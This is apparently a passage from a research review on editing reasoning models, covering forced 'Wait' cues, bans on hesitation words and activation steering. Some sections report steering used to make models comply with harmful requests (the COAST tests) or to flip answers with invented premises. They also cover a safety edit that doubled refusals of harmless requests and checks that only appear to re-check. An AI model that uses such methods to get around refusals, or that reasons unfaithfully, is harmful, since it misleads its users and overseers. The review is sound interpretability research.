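In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report the largest count of answers changing in each direction. They obtained an answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then queried it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The cue prompted a second attempt rather than being forced into a running chain. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

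| Task | Pairs of answers | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 320,000 | 32.2% | 50,574 (23% of wrong answers) | 23,500 (23% of right answers) |
| Cryptic crosswords | 83,200 | 9.7% | 5,380 (7% of wrong answers) | 5,004 (62% of right answers) |

In mathematics, accuracy rose by 8.4 points, but only because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that began with 90 percent right would fall to about 72 percent. A stronger model would probably keep more of its right answers, but a gain on hard problems is still weak evidence of a gain on easy ones. The researchers report no second attempt without the cue, so some of these changes may be ordinary sampling variation. That variation alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so it cannot account for the net gain in mathematics.

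### "Wait" after another edit

Forcing a "Wait" might be more useful when something has just gone wrong. Von Recum and colleagues added it immediately after each of their seven edits on logic problems. When the edit came a tenth of the way through the chain, average robustness rose by 0.9 points after a wrong step, 1.1 after a false fact, 3.0 after a paraphrase and 3.2 after a Wikipedia paragraph. It rose by 20.5 points after the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, but by only 6.7 when that edit came nine tenths of the way through. Many of the gains were small because there was little room for improvement. QwQ-32B, which already recovered almost every time, gained 0.3 points on average from the early "Wait", while EXAONE-Deep-32B gained 10.9.

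Yang and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they appended "But wait, let me think again" to their unhelpful thoughts. Accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points after incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, but by only 2 to 13 points after the others, including the irrelevant ones. Even after the large gains, accuracy was at most about half its normal level.

The position of the edit may again explain the difference. A "Wait" could send von Recum and colleagues' models back to a problem they had already started on. Yang and colleagues' models had not yet started on theirs, so "think again" could just as easily lead them to think more about photosynthesis. Incorrect and misdirecting thoughts are at least closer to the right question, so another attempt is more likely to expose the mistake.

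### Real checking or the appearance of it

The raspberry example contains a real check, because the second count includes a letter that the first one missed. Wu found responses that began "Let's re-check this" but then repeated the earlier solution without checking it. Both look like reflection, so the wording alone doesn't show whether a real check took place.

The best evidence that "Wait" can trigger real correction comes from models that do not normally reason at length. In *Self-Correction Bench*, appending "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 56.7 to 90.2 percent, close to the 90.8 percent of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B with thinking switched off rose from 4.5 to 79.3 percent. Simple repetition could not produce gains this large. But the benchmark tests only recovery from errors, so it does not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct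 answer.

A fair test would insert the same word after correct and incorrect steps and compare its effect with that of a neutral word. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *Inherited, Not Invented*. They first measured how often models write "Wait" unprompted, using pairs of partial solutions that differed by one inserted arithmetic error. A version of the open model OLMo-3 wrote it within two sentences in 73.7 percent of cases with an error and 25.4 percent of cases without one. A spontaneous "Wait" is therefore more likely after an error. Because a forced "Wait" appears whether or not there is an error, any benefit has to come from what the model writes next.

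Kou and colleagues then inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step. A language model acting as judge found revisions about 15 points more often after "Wait,", but an automatic search for changed numbers found no difference. Neither measure was reliable. The judge caught 27 percent of the revisions that human experts identified, and a second model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes flagged by the automatic search. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

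Another approach is to track the probability of the correct answer as the chain grows. *Oops, Wait* (2026) uses the point where this probability jumps to separate earlier uses of "wait", which extend or reconsider the reasoning, from later ones, which only re-verify it. The same method could show whether a forced "Wait" moved the model toward an answer or only added text after the model had settled on one. It would still need the neutral-word comparison, since the probability might have jumped anyway.

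### Banning hesitation words

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a method that prevents models from sampling words such as "Wait" and "Hmm". This shortened their reasoning chains without an overall loss of performance, which suggests that models don't need "Wait" to check their work. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) also concludes that such words are unnecessary, and that too many can trap a model in repeated self-reflection. Its 6,023 sampled responses averaged 106 such words each, 37 percent of which were "wait".

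A narrower ban blocks hesitation words only when the model was unlikely to write them. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that reflections that only confirm earlier work tend to start with low-probability words. Blocking "wait" when its probability was below a threshold of up to 0.3 shortened the output and preserved performance. The model could still begin useful reflections with other words.

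Some models do well while rarely writing "wait". Kou and colleagues found that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which scored 91.4 percent on MATH-500, wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. But selectively banning the word does not always work. Their method, which blocked it after steps where the model was confident, failed on four models to meet the criteria they had set in advance.

Von Recum and colleagues' view is that paraphrasing did harm by removing expressions of doubt. These results complicate that view, since models can be barred from using their most common hesitation words with little damage. But a ban, unlike a paraphrase, leaves the earlier text in the model's own style, and the model can still express doubt in other words.

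### Starting with a set phrase

An editor can also choose how the reasoning begins. In Yang and colleagues' recognition test, models told to judge a thought often started solving the problem instead. The researchers kept them on task by making every chain open with "Okay, so I need to figure out whether the thinking process provided".

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) turns the idea into a general method that inserts phrases at the start of the reasoning or anywhere within it. The method improved instruction following and safety behaviour compared with putting guidance in the prompt, and models attended more strongly to the inserted words. An inserted phrase can improve behaviour without improving reasoning, since the model may only be continuing in the direction it was given.

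Controls can help separate the effect of a phrase's meaning from the effect of adding any sentence. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret words such as "some" and "or", starts the model's reasoning with a sentence about the speaker's intent. It compares this with two sentences of equal length, one about careful reasoning and one about strict logic.

### Answers after an early stop

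Forcing the end-of-thinking marker early can produce an answer that the model would otherwise never give. Before its length-limited training, Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens on nearly every AIME and GPQA question when Zavidnyi and colleagues limited it to about 4,000. Closing its reasoning and prompting for an answer raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 on GPQA. Both gains are measured against responses that mostly contained no answer and so scored zero.

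A correct answer after an early stop may still lack support in the reasoning above it. In the two-digit problem, a model stopped after "500 + N = 9N − 12" can solve that equation to get 64, but a model stopped after only naming the number N has written nothing that supports 64, even if it gives that answer. This possibility makes the GPQA gain harder to interpret than the AIME gain, because GPQA is multiple-choice and a model can sometimes pick the right option from partial reasoning, prior knowledge or luck, while AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

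Long chains often contain the answer well before they end. Wu found that s1-32B could still answer correctly with only a third of its original output, whereas models with short chains began to fail when they lost about 100 tokens. So stopping early is less likely to leave an unsupported answer when the model has already solved the problem and is going over it again.

Models may also carry on reasoning after the marker. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) calls this "reasoning leakage" and finds that early stops on hard problems can make the final answer up to ten times longer than usual. The answer section may then contain the missing steps, so it would be misleading to judge whether the answer is supported by looking only at the truncated chain. Asking a model to hurry can instead cause what the paper calls "panic", in which the model ends its reasoning after using less than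 1 percent of its remaining space.

Accuracy doesn't show whether an answer was already in the chain, was worked out after the marker, or was guessed. A more direct test would stop the chain before the answer first appears, allow only a few tokens for the reply, and check whether the reply follows from the steps already written.

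## Activation steering: strength, duration and side effects

The edits in the last two sections all changed the transcript. In activation steering, the editor instead replaces the residual stream h at one layer of the network with

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and the coefficient α sets its strength. The layers above compute from h′ as they would have from h.

To build v, researchers usually run the model on text that shows a behaviour and on text that shows its opposite, record the residual stream at the chosen layer, and take the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including sycophancy, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for opposite or neutral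 behaviour, paired every prompt with 20 questions, and recorded the activations at layer 15.

Subtraction cancels only what the two sets of examples share. If most of the polite examples are about cooking and the impolite ones are not, the politeness vector will partly represent cooking. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by drawing about 90 percent of their examples from a single topic. The resulting vectors pointed largely in the topic's direction (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and steering scores fell by 46 percent. With the researchers' own method, which filters out directions along which examples of other concepts also vary, scores fell by only 12 percent. So when a vector labelled "uncertainty" changes a model's later reasoning, the cause may be something else that distinguished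 the two sets of examples.

### What the coefficient does

A simplified case shows why the strength matters so much. Suppose the vector reached the output layer unchanged. It would then add a fixed amount, αs, to the score of each token, where s measures how well that token matches the vector. The new probabilities would be

p′(token) ∝ p(token) × e^(αs)

A model that has written "8N =" might give "512" a probability of 99 percent and "sea" 1 percent. If steering adds 1 to the score of "sea", its probability rises to about 3 percent, and the algebra usually continues as before. Adding 5 raises it to 60 percent. Adding 10 raises it above 99 percent, and the equation has practically no influence on the next word. If the editor applies the same steering at the next position, the model will probably write "sea" again, and the text gets stuck in a loop.

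In a real network, the later layers transform the vector on its way to the output. They also rescale their input to a standard size, so a very large αv leaves little of the original h, which held the information about the problem. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses the effect mathematically and reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a "sweet spot" where the model favours words related to the target but its probabilities have not yet concentrated on a few tokens.

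Bas and Novak tried steering coefficients from 1 to 20. The target behaviour became stronger at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then weakened. Coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily as the coefficient rose, and approached zero at the largest values. Vectors built from more examples worked better at high coefficients. The measured separation between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering would work (r = −0.045).

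Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted. The evaluation used 1,000 prompts per behaviour, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

These averages probably exaggerate the harm from well-tuned steering, because Bas and Novak describe them as covering all trials, which would include coefficients far beyond the peak. The judge also gave a single score for logical consistency and fluency, so a fluent answer that contradicted itself could score the same as a consistent one in broken English. And the model was answering questions in character rather than working through a problem.

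Steering coefficients from different studies are not directly comparable. Bas and Novak multiplied the vector by α, whereas Xenos and colleagues also scaled it to the size of the activation at each token, so α = 0.5 always adds a vector half as long as the activation. The scaled version is easier to interpret because activations vary greatly in size between layers and models.

### A single push

Most steering adds the vector at every token, which makes it hard to tell whether later text changed because of earlier edits or ongoing ones. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by editing a single position to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests. They built a vector from 170 pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, then adjusted it to make the safe continuations more likely and the unsafe ones less likely. In the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek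 distillation, they added the vector at layer 20, at the third token of the chain of thought, and the model generated the rest without further steering.

On 273 harmful requests, steering raised the share of outputs with both safe reasoning and a safe answer from 29 to 82 percent, according to a language model trained to judge safety. The increase came from changing how the reasoning begins. Without steering, the model typically opens with "Okay, so I'm". In 94 percent of cases, steering changed the "I" to "the".

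The researchers then measured the effect of the changed activation separately from that of the changed word. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of safe responses, on the harmful requests and on a second set of 450.

| What the researchers changed | 273 requests | 450 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, with the next token free to change | +50.7 | +27.3 |
| Next token only | +49.6 | +26.8 |
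| Activation only, with the original next token forced | −0.2 | +0.7 |

About 98 percent of the gain came through the single changed word. The researchers edited an activation, but writing "the" into the transcript would have had almost the same effect. The new opening then led the model toward a refusal as it generated text normally.

The timing of the push mattered too. With the same vector at the same strength, the gain on the 273 requests was 27 to 55 points when the push came at any of the second to sixth tokens, but only 8 to 12 points at the seventh to ninth. When Zhang and colleagues made the reasoning start with a neutral phrase such as "First,", the best position moved to the fourth token after the phrase. The effect therefore depends on how far the model has got in choosing its opening. This fits Li and Goyal's finding that distracting text did the most harm at the start, before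 the model had begun its own line of reasoning.

The effect may be this large only in the DeepSeek distillations. In Qwen3-8B, which was already safe about 80 percent of the time, the same kind of edit raised safety by at most about 6 points on the 273 requests. Because the experiment measured safety, it shows that one edit can redirect a whole chain of reasoning, but it doesn't establish whether the steps still follow from one another.

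Even a single edit had side effects when the researchers applied it to every request. Refusals of harmless requests doubled from 5.3 to 10.7 percent, and a usefulness score fell from 92.0 to 87.4. Both returned almost to normal when the researchers first ran a simple classifier on the activation and applied the edit only to requests that looked harmful. The harmless requests were short everyday instructions, so the effect on mathematics or programming is unknown.

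### What remains after steering stops

After the editor stops pushing the activations, the effect can persist in the text written under steering and in the keys and values stored at the steered positions. The last row of the REACT table suggests that these stored keys and values had little influence on safety. Zhang and colleagues also measured their influence more directly by holding the later text fixed and comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit. The KL divergence (zero means identical probabilities) was 0.093 at the edited position, 0.001 one token later and 0.0002 after that. This test used a push about one eleventh as long as the real one, so the run with the forced original token is better evidence.

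*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested whether the lingering effects of repeated steering add up. The study took 789 answers that Qwen3-1.7B had written while a vector pushed it toward shorter reasoning at every paragraph break. It then ran each answer through the model twice with the wording fixed, once with the pushes and once without. For tokens immediately after a push, the median ratio of the probability with steering to the probability without it was 793. For all other tokens, which the pushes could affect only through stored keys and values, the median ratio was 1.00, and 99.1 percent of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

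This is good evidence against a large build-up, but small changes can still matter. The remaining 0.9 percent comes to about 17,000 tokens, or roughly 20 per answer, and any of them could occasionally have changed which word the model chose. The pushes were also sparse, since paragraph breaks make up only 3 to 5 percent of tokens.

Deliberately editing stored keys and values can have a lasting influence. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that changes them once, at every layer, after the model has read the prompt. Every later token then attends to the changed entries. The paper argues that this is more stable than steering activations at each step, where small changes can compound into "oversteering". The weak traces in the other two studies may therefore be due more to steering at a single, fairly high layer than to a general limit on what the stored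 state can carry.

Measurements over long conversations do show oversteering. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, through 20-turn conversations on five concepts, such as islands and pharmaceutical regulation. They kept the stored keys and values throughout and ran 30 conversations per method. The table gives the percentage of replies that a language model judged at least partly on concept and at least somewhat fluent, averaged over the first three and last three turns.

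| Method | On concept, start → end | Fluent, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 |
| Difference of means | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 |
| Principal components | 9 → 4 | 100 → 100 |
| Filtered vector (the researchers' own method) | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 |

Standard difference-of-means steering caused the replies to fall into repetition loops. The filtered vector also reduced fluency, but much less. The principal-components vector kept every reply fluent, but the replies hardly expressed the concept, so stable fluency alone does not show that steering worked.

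The steering stayed on for all 20 turns, so the collapse could have come from the stored states, the continued steering, or the model imitating its own earlier broken replies. Vitenko's test with fixed wording could distinguish these causes, but Xenos and colleagues do not report such a test. They also chose each method's strength using only the first turn, so it may have been too high for 20 turns.

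An editor can limit the build-up by stopping early. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, describe prefix steering, which applies a constant strength for the first k positions and then switches off. They also describe schedules in which the strength falls linearly to zero or decays exponentially.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can also change behaviours the editor did not intend to change, even when the text stays fluent. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering toward one behaviour affected each of 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found the range of strengths at which each vector produced no broken text, then tried five strengths within that range on up to 96 prompts. They steered at every token of the prompt and the reply. Gemma-4-31B scored all the replies, about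 128,000 per model, on each of the 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line relating a behaviour's score to the steering strength. They averaged the slopes to measure how steering one behaviour affects another. Depending on the model, between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a statistically significant effect. The median significant effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 over the full range of strengths, while random vectors moved scores by about 0.007. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine.

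Steering one behavior often affected a second behavior differently than steering the second affected the first. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs.

These opposite effects undermine a common safety check, which compares the angle between two steering vectors. The angle is the same whichever vector it is measured from, so it cannot predict that one effect will be positive and the other negative. Across the three models, the best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. A vector nearly at right angles to the refusal direction could still change how often the model refused.

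Their own forecast uses only unsteered text. They learn how activations at the steered layer relate to activations a few layers later, pass the steering vector through that map, and apply a simple classifier for each behaviour to the result. For the larger side effects it flagged, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases. That accuracy is useful for deciding what to test, but too low to replace testing.

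A trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in side effects. This could affect reasoning, because a push toward brevity may also remove explanation and checking. However, Ong and colleagues studied ordinary replies and did not measure the effect on later steps of a proof or calculation.

### Finding the least disruptive push

Instead of predicting side effects, an editor can look for a push that causes fewer of them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method for this called COAST. It keeps the activation's length fixed, which prevents the vector from swamping everything else, and fixes how closely the new activation x must align with the steering direction d. Among all the activations that meet both conditions, it chooses the one that minimises

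J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Steering's side effects can be measured as the expected squared change along directions other than the target. The matrix Σ sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Ideally, Σ would come from a full list of the features that the model represents, but nobody has such a list. COAST estimates it from activations on ordinary text, so the penalty is larger for directions that the model uses heavily.

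On a globe with the steering direction at the north pole, the required alignment fixes a latitude. Slerp, an existing method, moves straight north from h to that latitude. COAST starts from the point Slerp reaches and moves along the latitude to where J is lowest. If J weighted every direction equally, the two methods would give the same result.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four open-weight models to comply with harmful requests, then measuring their accuracy on six short benchmarks of 100 questions each. When plain vector addition made Gemma-2-9B comply with 30 to 40 percent of the harmful requests, the model's performance dropped by 10 to 20 percent. At equal compliance rates, models steered with COAST were up to 20 percent more accurate than those steered with plain addition.

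The comparison with Slerp is much closer. The table gives percentages averaged over steering strengths, listing Slerp's result first, then COAST's. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Average accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 / 52.1 | 66.0 / 65.7 | 67.7 / 68.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 / 54.8 | 60.1 / 60.4 | 60.3 / 62.6 |
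| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 / 6.9 | 71.4 / 71.4 | 61.7 / 62.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 / 19.5 | 71.9 / 72.2 | 83.4 / 85.2 |

Most of COAST's advantage over plain addition therefore probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed, which Slerp also does. The search along the latitude adds little on average. It raised scores in all four models on GSM8K, the benchmark that depends most on multi-step reasoning, but gains of 0.3 to 2.3 points on 100 questions are weak evidence.

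Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy fell as J rose on Qwen2.5-14B, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. This is less impressive than it sounds because the data points come from different steering strengths, and any measure that grows with strength would correlate with the loss of accuracy.

### Steering a reasoning model toward brevity

Vitenko's study gives the clearest evidence on how steering affects long reasoning. It used two models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds an activation from a description. Vitenko took descriptions of the activations at 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, and replaced each description's prediction of what came next with a prediction that the working would simply continue. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited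 descriptions and those rebuilt from the originals.

A small test measured the effect of a single steering push. Without steering, the model expressed doubt again in 96.5 percent of continuations generated from just before a paragraph that had originally begun with "Wait". One weak push toward continuing lowered this to 74.2 percent, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1 percent. Before an ordinary paragraph, a push toward doubt raised the rate of doubt from 8.8 to 35.1 percent.

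The full method added the brevity vector, scaled to the length of the activation, at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. On GSM8K, the model wrote 45.8 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, it wrote 31.3 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places, caused no measurable loss on MATH-500. Steering at that strength can therefore be harmless when applied only at paragraph breaks, and the loss of accuracy must come from the brevity vector's direction.

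The harm occurred mainly on hard problems. On MATH-500, accuracy was unchanged at the easiest of five difficulty levels and fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. On 128 competition problems, larger models lost accuracy too.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 points | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.7% | −3.2 points | 11.1% |
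| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6% | −5.4 points | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.4% | −5.6 points | 22.5% |

The likely reason is that steering removed some checks that would have caught mistakes. In the solution that supplied the vector, for example, the model calculated an area of 624, noticed that the problem gave it as 288, and concluded that its coordinates were wrong. Steering toward "continue" at that point would make the model more likely to build on the error. Vitenko notes that the experiments do not separate the loss of useful checks from other effects of steering.

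Useful checks are hard to protect because they are rare. In 1,000 unsteered solutions, only 1.8 percent of episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while in 41 percent the answer was already right and stayed right. A classifier using the model's activations could predict fairly well when a useful check was about to start, but switching off steering at those points preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random points.

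Banning hesitation words did more harm here than in the studies described earlier, where it seemed nearly harmless. On 400 problems from the same mathematics collection as MATH-500, banning them everywhere lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 5.1 points, compared with 3.1 for full-strength steering and 1.6 for half-strength. Banning them only at the start of paragraphs lowered the score by 2.6 points. On one problem, a model under this narrower ban continued checking its answer in Chinese, where the ban did not apply.

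Steering also caused language changes. At full strength, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37 percent of its attempts at the competition problems. At a higher strength than Vitenko eventually chose, the largest model ran to its token limit in 39 percent of attempts, which is often a sign of looping. Reversing the vector made the models express more doubt. On a set of almost entirely GSM8K questions, weak reversed steering nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs without a clear change in accuracy. Strong reversed steering left 55 percent of answers unfinished at the token limit and lowered accuracy by 5 points.

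Vitenko also looked for damage in solutions that ended correctly. A language model read 200 pairs of correct solutions, one steered and one unsteered, and judged whether each solution would make a good worked example for a student. It accepted 85.0 percent of the unsteered solutions and 83.5 percent of the steered ones. On the hardest problems it accepted 75.0 percent of the unsteered solutions and 67.5 percent of the steered ones, but there were only 40 pairs, so the difference is three solutions.

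## Steering toward a wrong answer: invented premises and unsupported conclusions

The steering vectors described so far represented a style or habit, such as brevity, but a vector can also represent an answer. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built vectors for "yes" and "no", steered models toward the wrong answer, and examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

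The experiments used Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, all from 2024. None is a reasoning model. They write a few sentences of working because they are prompted to, with four worked examples. Each yes-or-no question asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, or whether a statement follows from a few premises about order.

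### An answer that can be read before the reasoning

The prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:". At that colon, the model has processed the question but has written nothing. Cox and colleagues recorded the residual stream x there for 500 training questions per task, sorted the questions by the answer the model eventually gave, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = mean(x, where the answer was "yes") − mean(x, where the answer was "no")

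For a new question, the cosine similarity between x and w predicts the answer. A simple classifier like this, trained on activations, is called a probe. Its score here is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random question whose final answer is "yes" above a random one whose final answer is "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

The table gives the range across the five models. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers per model and task, and give the percentage that changed when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a version that GPT-5 had minimally altered to imply the opposite answer.

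| Task | Probe AUC | Changed, no reasoning | Changed, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The best probes detected the answer the model was going to give, not just the correct answer. On anachronisms, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUC of 1.000, although the model answered only 87 percent of the questions correctly. A probe that tracked only the correct answer would have failed on the questions the model got wrong.

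Written reasoning helped most on logical deduction, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers in the text. Comparing tasks supports this inference, but comparing models counts against it. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic, going from 65.4 to 89.6 percent correct, and had the best logic probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst. A weak probe may sometimes mean only that the model's answers are close to guesses.

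An answer that can be read early may still change. The probes were almost perfect on anachronisms, yet wrong reasoning overturned more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that later text can override it. This description is better than "pre-committed", which they use elsewhere.

### Flipping the answer

To test whether w influences the answer, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added αw to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. They chose the sign of α to push toward the wrong answer and varied its size from 2 to 20. Steering flipped more than half of the answers. The researchers randomised the order of the options (A) and (B), so the vector could not have worked just by favouring one letter.

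Strong steering in any direction might disrupt a model, so the researchers also steered with random vectors. They drew a new one for each question, at right angles to w and of the same length. Random steering also flipped answers, at a rate that levelled off around 50 percent, which is what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. Steering with w flipped more answers than random steering in every model and task. The gap was widest in the two largest models, which random steering disrupted less.

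The control shows that not every push of this size has the same effect, but it doesn't show that the model was still reasoning about the question. A model that said "yes" to everything would flip every "no" answer without any reasoning. Vectors of equal length can also do unequal damage, since later layers may respond strongly to w and barely react to a random direction. A closer control would scale up the random push until it produced as many unreadable answers as w did. At high strengths, many outputs contained no readable answer, so the flip rates there describe only the readable ones.

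Learned vectors do not always pass this control. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) steered models to change how readily they abandon an answer when a user objects. In OLMo-2 7B, the learned vector had no more effect than a random one of the same length.

### True premises, valid conclusions

One of the test sentences was "Lionel Messi shot a free throw", which is implausible because Messi plays soccer and free throws belong to basketball. When steered toward "yes" with α = 8, the model called Messi a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. Its conclusion follows logically from this false premise.

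Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether the reasoning behind each flipped answer contained a false premise, and whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. The table shows the four possible results, with counts from a random sample of 200 judged answers. The example for each result uses the sentence about Messi and the wrong answer "plausible".

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
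|---|---|---|
| **All premises true** | Sound reasoning: 5 | Non-entailment: 40. "Messi is a soccer player. Free throws are part of basketball. So it is plausible." |
| **Some premise false** | Invented premise: 47. "Messi is a basketball player. Free throws are part of basketball. So it is plausible." | Incoherent: 108. "Messi is a tennis player. Free throws are part of basketball. So it is plausible." |

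Cox and colleagues call invented premises "confabulation" and the incoherent category "hallucination". Sound reasoning can't lead to a wrong answer, so the five cases the judge labeled sound are mistakes by the judge. Every flipped answer must therefore belong to one of the other three categories. Some invented premises and some non-entailment are expected, so the informative result is how common each one is.

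Incoherent reasoning made up 54 percent of the sample, more than invented premises and unsupported conclusions combined, although the paper's abstract presents those two as the ways that steered reasoning fails. Of the 155 answers with at least one false premise, only 47 (30 percent) reached a conclusion that the premises supported.

These counts mix all models, tasks and steering strengths. The share of incoherent reasoning rose with strength and was consistently higher on logical deduction, so weakly steered answers on the other tasks would look better than the pooled figures. Three randomly chosen answers give an idea of the range:

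- **Strength 2, Qwen 2.5 1.5B:** told that Mel finished a golf tournament above Ada, the model inferred that Ada finished above Mel and concluded that Ada came first (invented premise).
- **Strength 12, Gemma 2 2B:** the model correctly repeated that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest (non-entailment).
- **Strength 12, Qwen 2.5 3B:** asked about wishing to be disabled, the model wrote circular sentences containing the non-word "choyevness" (incoherent).

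The golf example is hard to attribute to steering. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gets only 67.6 percent of the logic questions right without steering, so it could easily have reversed Ada and Mel on its own. Cox and colleagues classified only steered answers. Classifying the models' unsteered wrong answers in the same way would show how much steering adds to the pattern.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 answers again, 81.5 percent of the labels stayed the same. Of the 87 answers it first labelled as invented premises or non-entailment, it moved 24 to the incoherent category. This test measures the judge's consistency with itself, not its agreement with human readers. Some labels are also matters of opinion. One model defended "telling on people" as a form of whistleblowing, and the judge counted this as a false premise, but whether tattling resembles whistleblowing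 is debatable, unlike whether Messi plays basketball.

### Whether the reasoning simply collapses

Cox and colleagues argue that strong steering doesn't change the answer simply by breaking the model's reasoning. They note that random steering was less effective, and that an answer like the one about Messi requires intact reasoning because the false premise has to support the conclusion.

The reply holds for the invented premises. The sentence about Messi is plausible only if his sport matches the sport of the action, and a random false fact would rarely make them match. The reply holds less well for the sample as a whole, since in 148 of the 200 answers the conclusion did not follow from the premises. Steering seems to produce some targeted changes and a good deal of damage, and the mixture probably depends on the steering strength.

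Another objection is that steering changes the answer by changing the text. Cox and colleagues respond by pointing to non-entailment, in which a model writes only true premises but still gives the wrong answer. They argue that the written reasoning cannot have caused the change in those cases.

But the vector was also active while the model wrote its answer. A push toward "yes" then could override sound reasoning without affecting the earlier steps. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest switching the vector off before the final answer, which they leave to future work. If non-entailment then disappeared, that would mean steering the last few words had caused it. The invented premises might well remain, because "Messi is a basketball player" would still be in the transcript. In Zhang and colleagues' safety experiment, almost all of a push's effect came through a single changed word.

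### Results on reasoning models

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms and was considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering changed few answers in any task, and no more than random pushes did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out their answers mostly in the chain of thought, so an early leaning toward one answer has less influence.

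Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found some support for this in the same model. They cut its reasoning off after each sentence, forced an answer, and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence most. That sentence typically came 43 to 68 percent of the way through the chain. The final answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers in the text up to that sentence, compared with 95 percent when they changed numbers only in the text after it. However, they excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, so these results cannot show how often an answer comes first.

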